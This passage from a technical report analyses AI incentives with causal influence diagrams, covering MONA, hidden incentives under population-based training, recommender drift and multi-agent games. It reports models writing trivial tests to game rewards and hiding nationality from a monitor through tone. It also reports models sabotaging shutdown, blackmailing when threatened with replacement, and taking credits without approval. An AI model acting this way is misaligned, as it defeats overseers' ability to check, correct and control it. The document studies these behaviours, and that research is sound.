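The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, so their results may not carry over to current models. Each episode had two steps, and the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards at each step. The agents differed only in whether the reward from the second step could reinforce the first step.

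In Test-driven Development, the model writes ten tests for a coding problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The first reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The causal path to a hack therefore runs from the tests, through how easy they are to pass, to the reward for the code.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA model simply sorted the list, and it did better on the good tests despite getting less reward in training. (The prompts told the model to be a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. This may have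 affected which strategies it explored.)

In Loan Application, the model first summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

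The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the ordinary model scored higher. Yet a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none in either model's summaries. To test whether the ordinary model was using nationality anyway, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

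This is good evidence that the reward for the decision caused the hidden signal, but weaker evidence that the model hid the signal to get past the monitor, which is how the paper describes the environment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

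### How approval can restore the path

Approval gives a short-sighted agent a reason to take actions whose rewards come later. Without approval, the agent in Camera Dropbox needed a longer horizon to complete the task. The approval didn't have to be perfect, but very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval did.

The source of the approval matters more. In one version of Loan Application, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval. The hacking came back, with the agent learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision. In the diagram, this adds a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval utility node. The agent's horizon was as short as before, but the reward for the decision could now reach the agent within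 a single step.

They therefore recommend that approval depend on what an overseer predicts, not on what happens when someone carries out the plan. An overseer who waited for the final outcome and calculated approval from it would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from small classifiers trained to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent showed no cheating but did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, and ran most set-ups only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

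### Hacks that MONA does not prevent

MONA gives no protection against a hack that takes only one step. In Test-driven Development, the model could read the tests at the second step and write code that just returns the expected answers. The model could also hack over several steps by chance, if the action that sets up the hack happens to earn a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues say that because of these accidental hacks, they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out multi-step hacking in general, though they consider such hacks much less dangerous than ones that training actively searches for.

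The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action. In the discussion of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a post about the paper, one commenter worried, without experimental evidence, that training would produce actions that look good to the judge and accomplish nothing. A co-author of the paper replied, also without experimental evidence, that a fairly weak agent would be more likely to waste a few steps than to fool the overseer repeatedly.

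Another commenter asked for a comparison in which the overseer chooses the actions itself. If the overseer did as well as the MONA agent, training the agent would have little point. The reply was that, on the measures of what the designers really wanted, the MONA agents became better during training than the model they started from. This answers the question only if the overseer is no more capable than that starting model.

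## When the behaviour has another cause

An agent may ignore an incentive that its environment contains, or show the predicted behaviour for some unrelated reason. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, deal with this by separating three claims about an incentive:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, such as its reward or accuracy.
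- It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behaviour.

A causal influence diagram (CID), even with all the numbers filled in, shows only whether an incentive is present. For example, ordinary machine learning has an incentive to memorise the test answers, because doing so would raise the model's score. Researchers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

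Krueger and colleagues' main example is a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click on. It could raise its score by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. This incentive is hidden if the training method doesn't account for how recommendations affect who comes back. A different training method might reveal the incentive, but the recommender might still not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too difficult.

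When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, an observer can't tell whether the incentive was hidden or the learner wasn't good enough to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that any learner should pursue an incentive once it is revealed. They call these unit tests, after programmers' checks on single pieces of code. In both, the learner is meant to care only about the current step, and it fails the test if it gives up performance now to make later steps easier.

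### A dilemma against one's past self

In one test, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. It cannot see what that action was. These are its rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, whatever the agent did last time. If the agent weights the next reward by γ, cooperating changes its total by γ − ½, which is a gain only when γ is above ½. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so an agent that does what its objective implies should always defect. It then gets −½ at every step, while an agent that always cooperates gets 0.

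The two diagrams for this game are the writer's own. They have the same arrows:

- Previous action → current reward.
- Current action → current reward.
- Current action → next state → next reward, where the next state is just a record of the current action.

Neither diagram has an information link, because the agent observes nothing. For the one-step objective, the current reward is the only utility node. No directed path leads from the action through the next state to that node, so there can be no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the next state. For a longer objective, the next reward is also a utility node, and the diagram admits an ICI on the next state. Farquhar and colleagues rely on the same difference between one-step and longer objectives in MONA.

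Suppose γ is 0.3. The agent defects, and it would gain 0.3 if the next state were "cooperated" instead. By the formal definition, that difference means there is an ICI on the next state. But the agent's influence on that state lowers its total reward, as with the recommender that annoys its users, and it has no reason to cooperate. A designer should therefore report the threshold of ½ as well as the presence of an ICI.

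Krueger and colleagues can also vary how much current reward an agent gives up by cooperating. If the amount is 0, cooperating doesn't change the current reward. If it is negative, cooperating increases the current reward, so even a short-sighted agent should cooperate. These versions are useful baselines because a learner that cooperates about equally often at every setting is probably acting at random.

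### A prediction that changes the next target

In the other test, the learner takes no actions in the usual sense and only predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly 0 at the next step and so perfectly predictable.

Predicting *c* for a number with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an expected squared error of 1 + *c*². A prediction of 0.5 therefore adds 0.25 to the expected error compared with a prediction of 0, and the learner must predict very slightly more than 0.5 to cross the threshold. Crossing it reduces the other number's variance from σ² to 0, which lowers the expected error at the next step by σ². If the next loss has weight γ, crossing the threshold reduces the total expected loss when γσ² is more than about ¼. With full weight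 (γ = 1), σ² itself must exceed about ¼. Krueger and colleagues give no value for σ², so readers can't check how strong the incentive was.

The paper is also inconsistent about which target's prediction affects the other target's variance. In the introduction, a high prediction for the first target reduces the variance of the second, but in the method section the reverse is true. The method section is probably right, because the results plot the second prediction. The loss from predicting high and the gain from lower variance are the same either way, but anyone who rebuilds the test has to choose one version.

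### How the learners did

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every *T* steps, it compares their performance on the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimised only the current step's reward, and the rewards were unchanged.

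Learners often failed the tests when populations were large and the intervals between comparisons were short. They cooperated in the dilemma and made high predictions in the other test. So changing only the training procedure revealed a hidden incentive.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to a different copy after every step. Cooperating still lowers a learner's own reward by ½, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with a comparison after every step, in which learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

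### Two routes to the same cooperation

Learners also cooperated when *T* was 1. Population-based training then compares rewards from a single step, so the cooperation in that case can't be due to the training procedure optimising over a longer horizon than the learners do.

A different diagram, also the writer's own, accounts for this. Population-based training selects whole policies, and the same policy usually chose both the previous action and the current one. If the policy is the decision node, there are two paths to the current reward: policy → current action → reward, and policy → previous action → reward. A steady cooperator gets 0 on any given step and a steady defector gets −½, so the procedure tends to keep the cooperator. Context swapping cuts the path through the previous action, because another learner took that action. A learner then gains ½ by defecting, whichever state it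 is in.

Krueger and colleagues give an example in which five agents all cooperate and get 0. One of them switches to defecting and gets ½, so the procedure copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector faces its own past defection and gets −½. The copy has taken over a cooperator's environment, so it gets ½, and the procedure copies it over the original, leaving the number of defectors at two. If the example is continued for one more step, both defectors face their own past defections and get −½, and the procedure starts replacing them with cooperators.

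Past and present actions can be correlated even without a population. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a Q-learning agent that put no weight on future rewards. The agent estimated each action's value by averaging all the rewards it had received for that action. It chose at random on 10% of steps and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimate. In 3 of 5 runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

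For example, suppose the agent has spent half its time favouring each action and splits its random choices evenly between them.

- Most of its acts of cooperation come from the period when it favoured cooperation, so they usually followed another act of cooperation. They average about −0.10.
- Most of its defections come from the other period and usually followed another defection. They average about −0.41.

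Cooperation looks better overall, even though defecting pays ½ more in either state. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The pattern can also sustain itself. While the agent cooperates, its occasional random defections earn ½ and gradually raise the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts choosing to defect, gets −½ from the second defection onwards, and soon goes back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, the two estimates stayed close together at about −0.07, which fits this explanation. Agents that settled on defecting had estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the −0.45 and −0.95 that the rewards imply for a steady defector.

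The effect is fragile, however. In the full set of 30 runs, the agent failed by cooperating in 10, a lower rate than the 3 in 5 shown in the main text. It did so only when Krueger and colleagues gave it a made-up memory of defecting and getting −½, and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. When cooperation did occur, it lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

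The Q-learning agent was one of two controls, and can exploit the correlation without having a longer horizon. For the other, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and had it maximise the total reward over the last *T* steps. Learners then cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1, as expected if a longer horizon causes cooperation.

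The controls show that either mechanism can produce cooperation by itself, but not how much each contributed under population-based training. A designer who sees an agent cooperate in this game therefore can't conclude that it is working towards future rewards, even though the game has only two actions and four possible rewards.

### Drift in a simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender picks an article type to put at the top. The more the top article interests users, the more loyal they become to the service, and loyal user types visit more often. Users also become more interested in whichever article type they were shown, so their interests change no matter why the recommender picked it.

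With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster. The interests also changed more overall. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the training had revealed an incentive to change the users.

A more accurate recommender might change users' interests more even if it gains nothing from the change, because showing people what they already like makes them like it even more. Krueger and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training still caused more change than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. However, users with stronger interests are easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the change in interests, and holding it equal doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive.

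Farquhar and colleagues reran a version of the simulation with a reward for clicks and drew its diagram. One path runs from the article through the user's interests to later clicks. Another runs through the user's loyalty, which affects who visits and so who can click. They considered it legitimate to build loyalty through good service but not to change users' interests, so they used a path-specific objective to remove only the first path.

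To do this, they changed the score that population-based training used to pick the best recommenders. In the simplest version, the score was calculated as if users still had their original interests. The articles still changed users' interests, but a recommender no longer got credit for the resulting clicks. Over 100 runs, interests changed less than with the ordinary score, while accuracy stayed similar and loyalty changed at about the same rate. This is better evidence of an incentive than a comparison between training algorithms, because only the objective differed.

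Interests still drifted, though, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. A random policy has no objective, so drift alone doesn't show that there is an incentive. A designer can measure how much drift the incentive causes by running the same recommender with and without the path in its objective. The random policy is a useful additional baseline, but it also differs from the recommender in accuracy.

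Context swapping worked badly here. In the rerun, interests at first changed less because the recommender learned more slowly. Later, moving between environments made it more accurate, and interests ended up changing more. Farquhar and colleagues argue that swapping only weakens the incentive, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, and because the copies of the environment grow apart, so another copy no longer shows what would have happened without the learner. Krueger and colleagues had also found that swapping failed in this simulation, and thought the best recommendations might differ between copies that had grown apart.

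### Why removing the incentive may not be enough

The simulated users' interests are not stable. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is stable but still easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

Making people type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes their work prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete the work. Removing an agent's incentive to interfere with a system prevents deliberate interference, but the agent can still do harm by accident, so the method suits systems that already withstand accidents.

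Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences in many directions. But they note that this would fail if the articles someone finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. A recommender that optimises only for interest would then shift the person's beliefs in a predictable direction, even though there is no ICI on those beliefs.

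One example of harmless-looking behaviour with bad results is enough to show that a system is unstable. Showing that a system is stable is harder, and Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. When a toy environment is unstable by design, as this one is, the amount of harm shows very little about what the agent was trying to do.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

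Tests of language models raise the same problem, and researchers usually can't retrain the model with a different objective to find the cause. The best-known example began when Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some sabotaged the shutdown and carried on.

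*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's later results for thirteen models. Without an instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it 88 to 95% of the time. When the user prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

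At least three explanations fit the original behaviour. In each of the following diagrams, which are the writer's own, the model's action affects whether its machine keeps running. They differ in the utility node:

- If the model values survival, the utility node is whether the machine keeps running.
- If it wants to finish the task whatever the user says, the utility node is the number of problems solved, and staying on is a means to that.
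- If it wants to do what the user wants, the utility node is the user's approval. This depends on which instruction the user considers more important, and the model can't observe that. A clearer prompt adds an information link.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran matched versions that help separate these explanations. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied over 1,000 runs. The writer made the predictions, assuming that each motive is strong enough to decide the outcome.

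| Version | Survival | Finishing the task | The user's wishes | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, no instruction about it | Resists | Resists | Uncertain | 7% |
| The same, with an instruction to allow shutdown | Resists | Resists | Usually complies | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown explicitly taking priority | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
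| Shutdown after the task, original instructions | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

Only the third explanation fits every row. The version in the last row is especially useful because it removes the conflict with the task without adding any instruction about priorities. A model that strongly valued survival would still have had a reason to resist there. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

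Gemini's failures to comply may also reflect ambiguity about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Its written reasoning raised this question in a third of the failures under the original prompt, and in 89% of those under the instruction to allow shutdown. One commenter on the post thought the instructions were clear enough, since someone told to let go of their pen if asked during a maths quiz wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied that the situation was more like an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably think the announcement was part of the puzzle.

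The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including trying to save answers, which is not sabotage. The prompt that raised compliance from 84% to 100% gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep asking for problems. The model had sometimes stopped acting altogether because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown, so some of the rise may come from explaining how to comply.

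Google DeepMind also didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most under Palisade's clearer prompts. Thorstad cites the clarified prompts as a reason to doubt that Palisade's results show strong resistance. That is fair for o3, but we can't infer from it what Grok 4 would have done. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain, as long as clear instructions override it, but argues that this environment is a poor test for one. Palisade's researchers have since said that they, too, attribute the resistance mostly to a drive to finish the task, and that they never claimed to have found a survival drive. So the two groups disagree less about the cause than their exchange might suggest, although Palisade still stresses that clearer instructions did not eliminate the behaviour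 in every model.

A larger disagreement in the comments on Google DeepMind's post was about whether the cause matters. One side argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is already showing the behaviour that safety researchers have long predicted. They reasoned that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a model could work this out anew in each conversation without any lasting wish to survive. On this view, clearer instructions fix only one case. The other side thought it mattered a great deal whether a model takes its goal from the prompt or has one of its own, because a developer who controls the goal can also add a rule that obedience comes first.

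The shutdown experiment can't show whether such rules will keep working as models become more capable and their tasks longer, which is the main question. A task-driven model can still do harm, and Google DeepMind itself takes the results as a sign that ambiguous instructions could cause accidents.

### Other tests of self-preservation

In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, a model learns from a company's emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that most models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their priorities. This is evidence against the idea that an assigned goal is always the cause. But Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell whether the models wanted to survive, wrongly believed their survival was good for the company, or distrusted the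 set-up. They suspected a combination of these.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds another possible cause. Harm was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the model may have treated the scenario as a problem with one solution. The review rates the overall evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak, and notes that the experiments tested only reactions to an immediate threat, not quieter strategies such as hiding abilities or acquiring resources.

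*Instrumental Choices* tries to avoid these problems with seven ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It can request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Every task comes in eight versions, and most comparisons are between versions that differ in one factor, such as monitoring or the clarity of the rules. In one pair, the shortcut is permitted in both versions but useful in only one. If an agent takes it equally often in both, its usefulness can't be the reason.

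Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the official procedure didn't work, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the matched baseline (about 33 more cases in 210 runs). This fits the distinction between how much a plan depends on a variable and how much an agent would lose by behaving well. When the official procedure works, an agent can finish the task without the shortcut, so it loses little by following the rules.

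Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical model behaves. The paper uses "instrumental convergence behaviour" only to describe what the agents did and makes no claim about why. That caution seems right, because a model might also act this way if it treats a blocked procedure as a sign that the rules no longer apply.

### What does a prompted model maximise?

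A language model that is given a toy environment only through a prompt was not trained on that environment's reward, so the designer has to decide what the utility node should represent. It could be the score described in the prompt, the user's approval, or the model's own preferences, and each choice can give different incentives.

The designer also has to choose the utility node before seeing the results. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) shows that if any utility function is allowed, you can describe anything as an agent. For example, if the utility function gives every outcome the same value, every action is optimal, so the description is never wrong but predicts nothing. A designer who picks the utility node to fit a model's behaviour has the same problem, because some utility function will fit whatever the model does.

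Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences work as incentives. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and used the answers to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were consistent, predicting about 94% of held-out choices.

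The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. In this report's diagram of the setup, the path is writing quality → winning → outcome. If the ranking represented the model's utility, the model should write better when the prize is an outcome it ranked high.

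A panel of language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which prize was attached to which:

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry judged | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prize ranked high or low by the model | High-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for a strong effort | With the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no stated prize | Harmful prize | 40.5% |

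The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The second shows that the models could write better and that the judges could recognise the improvement. So the ranking, though consistent, is a poor choice for the utility node in these tasks.

This doesn't prove that the models have no preferences that matter elsewhere. They may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case they saw no connection between their writing and the promised prize. The models wrote worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause, so the text about the prize could affect the writing. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than an attempt to prevent the outcome.

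Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, also found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs with two models. Su argues that a promised reward counts as an incentive only if it enters the agent's decision, for instance as a budget the agent can spend. This condition is useful for toy environments, where a designer may write "you will get 10 points" in a prompt and draw an arrow in the diagram that corresponds to nothing in the model.

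Su's comparison is less convincing as a test of motivation. Changing the resources an agent had at run time raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. But an agent with more resources can succeed more often without being more motivated, so this result may only reflect greater ability.

A designer could also let the model draw the diagram. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had models build a CID of each task with functions based on the PyCID library, then put the diagram in their prompt. One example has two utility nodes, for helpfulness and safety. On a benchmark of risky code, GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with the diagram and 31% of the time with an ordinary safety prompt.

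These were 2024 models, so the size of the effect is dated. More importantly for a toy environment, the method doesn't establish what the models maximise. The software checks a diagram for faults such as loops and disconnected nodes, but it doesn't check whether the arrows or utility nodes are correct. A model may label a utility node "safety" because the prompt asks it to act safely, and the diagram then affects its behaviour as any other prompt text would.

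## Environments with several agents

In the barging environment, the person in the way follows a fixed rule. If that person were a second agent that could learn to stand somewhere else, each agent's best policy would depend on the other's. Testing claims about deception or negotiation requires an environment with two such agents, because the claims are about how one agent affects another.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) extend the SCIM to several agents and call the result a structural causal game. A SCIM is a structural causal game with one agent. Each decision node and utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent maximises the expected sum of its own utilities. The other variables have functions and chance terms, as before. Once all the agents have chosen their policies, an analyst can calculate the effect of any intervention.

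With several agents, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium rather than an optimal policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have many equilibria.

### A hiring game

Hammond and colleagues' main example is a game about education and hiring. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The payoffs are:

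- The worker gets 5 for a job. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2.
- The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. Rejecting a hard worker costs it 1, and rejecting a lazy one costs nothing.

The diagram has two information links, temperament → university and university → hiring. Temperament, university and hiring all have arrows to the worker's utility, while only temperament and hiring have arrows to the firm's.

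If *h* is the probability that an applicant is hard-working, hiring gives the firm 3*h* − 2(1 − *h*) on average and rejecting gives it −*h*. The firm therefore does better by hiring when *h* is above ⅓. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium. The firm's averages in the last column follow from the payoffs.

| Who goes to university | Graduates hired | Non-graduates hired | Worker's average | Firm's average |
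|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | With any probability | Always | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half of hard workers, no lazy ones | Always | 4 times in 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Everybody | Always | At most 3 times in 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, even lazy workers get a degree. It gives them 5 − 2 = 3, and they could expect at most ⅗ × 5 = 3 without one.

We can check whether the worker has an ICI on the hiring decision by holding the firm's policy fixed and applying the single-agent definition. Suppose nobody goes to university. If the firm would hire graduates too, a degree would make no difference to the hiring decision, so there is no ICI. If the firm would reject graduates, replacing the real decision with the one a graduate would get cuts the worker's total from 5 to 0, so there is an ICI. Both cases are equilibria of the same game with the same payoffs, and an observer couldn't tell them apart because no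 graduate ever applies.

The parameters of a single-agent environment determine whether an incentive is present, but with two agents the designer also has to specify which equilibrium they have reached. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an incentive occurs in some equilibria or in all of them. The PyCID library can list the equilibria of small games.

### Which policies depend on which

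A mechanised graph shows which agents would adapt to a change in the game. It adds a mechanism variable for each rule or policy, as in Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents. An arrow from one of these variables to an agent's policy variable means the agent may need to know that rule or policy to choose its own best policy.

Koller and Milch devised a test for such arrows between policies, called strategic relevance, and Hammond and colleagues extended it to the rules for all variables. To test whether the rule for a variable *V* matters to an agent's decision *D*:

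1. Add a node for the rule, with an arrow into *V*.
2. Treat *D* and everything the agent observes before choosing it as known.
3. Check whether an unblocked path connects the new node to any of the agent's utilities downstream of *D*. If one does, the rule is relevant.

In the hiring game, a path connects the worker's policy to the firm's utility: policy → university ← temperament → firm's utility. University is a collider on this path, and the firm observes it when making its decision, so the path is open. Intuitively, a degree is evidence of hard work only if the worker's policy makes hard workers more likely to get one.

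The firm's policy is also relevant to the worker, because hiring affects the worker's utility. The mechanised graph therefore has a loop, although the ordinary diagram has none. The firm's payoffs affect the worker's choice only by changing the firm's policy.

Hammond and colleagues also give a broader test, which treats as relevant any rule that affects how often the agent makes a particular observation. If no worker were ever lazy, all plans for lazy workers would be equally good, because nobody would use them. The distribution of temperaments is therefore relevant to the worker's policy under the broader test, but not under the narrower one, which requires a sensible choice even in situations that never arise.

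### Influences that the path test misses

The path test can fail when another part of the system adapts. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an actor-critic system, such as A2C. If such a system learns to play the barging game, a well-trained critic scores barging at 10 and the long way at 1, so the actor barges.

If the actor is the agent, its utility is the critic's score for the action it chose. The action affects the person's position, and the position affects the reward, but neither the position nor the reward has an arrow to that score. The path test therefore rules out an ICI on the position. This matches the definition, because moving the person back onto the path would leave the score at 10.

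The actor behaves as if it were trying to move the person. If the designers cut the reward for taking the short way and retrained the system, the critic would score barging lower and the actor would stop doing it. The influence runs through the mechanisms, since the reward rule shapes the critic's scores, which shape the actor's policy. Kenton and colleagues' remedy is to replace the actor and critic with a single agent, which works here but not when two agents have different objectives.

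Commitment causes a similar failure. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) discusses a game in which a leader picks "top" or "bottom" and a follower picks "left" or "right". Top always gives the leader more than bottom, so the leader picks top, the follower picks left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom before the game begins, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3.

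The ordinary diagram has no arrow between the two decisions, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the follower's choice. But a leader that commits to bottom does so only because of how the commitment affects the follower. The leader's policy influences the follower's policy, and only the mechanised graph has an arrow for this influence. A designer who lets one agent read another's code or instructions creates the same kind of path.

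### Two ways to reduce the problem to one decision

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision tests to a larger problem. One is to hold every other policy fixed, as the barging calculation did for the second action.

The drawback is that real policies adapt. Suppose only hard workers go to university. A firm that sees degrees can hire only graduates, for an average payoff of ½ × 3 = 1.5, while a firm that can't see them does best by hiring everyone, for an average of 0.5. Seeing the degree is therefore worth 1 to the firm when the worker's policy is fixed.

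But a lazy worker who notices this policy can get 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university and 0 by staying away. Once both sides have adapted, the firm averages 0.5 in every equilibrium, the same as when it can't see degrees. The worker averages 5 if the firm can't see degrees and as little as 3.5 if it can. Information can even make the agent that receives it worse off, since an opponent who knows the agent has it may act more cautiously.

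Response incentives are an exception. They concern how a decision would change under an intervention that the agents could not prepare for, so their definition holds the policies fixed.

Fixing the other choices is also reasonable when they have already been made. Hammond and colleagues do this with an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. By the robot's last decision, the human has already acted. The diagram has a path from the human's preferences through the human's action to the robot's decision, so it admits a response incentive on the preferences, which is what the designers want. The robot's action also affects the final state and therefore the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on that state.

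The second reduction treats an agent's whole policy as one decision. In the barging environment, the agent would choose between complete plans, such as "barge, then take the short way". This lets the later action adapt to the earlier one, but an analyst can no longer say which action the incentive belongs to. It also works only for a single agent, because two agents with different utilities don't choose their policies together.

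### Whether the other player knows about a change

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if agents learn about it before choosing their policies, so they can adapt to it, and post-policy if they learn about it afterwards and keep their old policies. For trained agents, the difference is roughly whether the designer retrains them after changing the environment.

Suppose someone forces every worker to go to university. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old policy, and the worker averages 5*q* − 1.5, where *q* is the probability that the firm hires a graduate. In the equilibrium where nobody went to university, *q* can be anything, so the average can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list only these two extremes. If the firm does know, it realises that half of the graduates are hard-working and hires them all, so the worker averages 3.5.

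In Hammond and colleagues' pre-policy example, a lottery sends half of all workers to university. A degree is then no evidence of hard work, so the firm hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff is 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25.

Removing an arrow from a toy environment is ambiguous in the same way. If a designer starts from the equilibrium in which everybody goes to university and hides the degree from the firm, the firm hires everyone. A worker who knows about the change stops going, which raises the worker's average from 3.5 to 5, while a worker who doesn't know keeps going and still averages 3.5. A designer who removed the arrow without retraining the worker would therefore see the same behaviour in both versions, and could wrongly conclude that the worker never went to university to impress the firm.

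Retraining both agents solves that problem, but the starting equilibrium still matters. If nobody went to university in the original game, nobody will go in the matched version either, so comparing the two games is uninformative. It is therefore better to choose payoffs under which every equilibrium produces the behaviour the environment is meant to test.

Mishra and colleagues point out that hiding the degree also means the firm's best policy no longer depends on the worker's. They call an intervention "incentive invariant" if it leaves all such dependencies between mechanisms unchanged. A designer who wants to change only what one agent sees can check the matched version for this property, though the check covers only which dependencies exist, not how strong they are.

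Mishra and colleagues' framework also covers changes that only some agents know about. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 5. When Alice alone learns that mutual cooperation will now set them both free, the framework orders the changes so that each player chooses a policy when the game matches what that player knows. If the news is false, the analyst changes the payoff, lets Alice choose her policy, changes the payoff back and then lets Bob choose.

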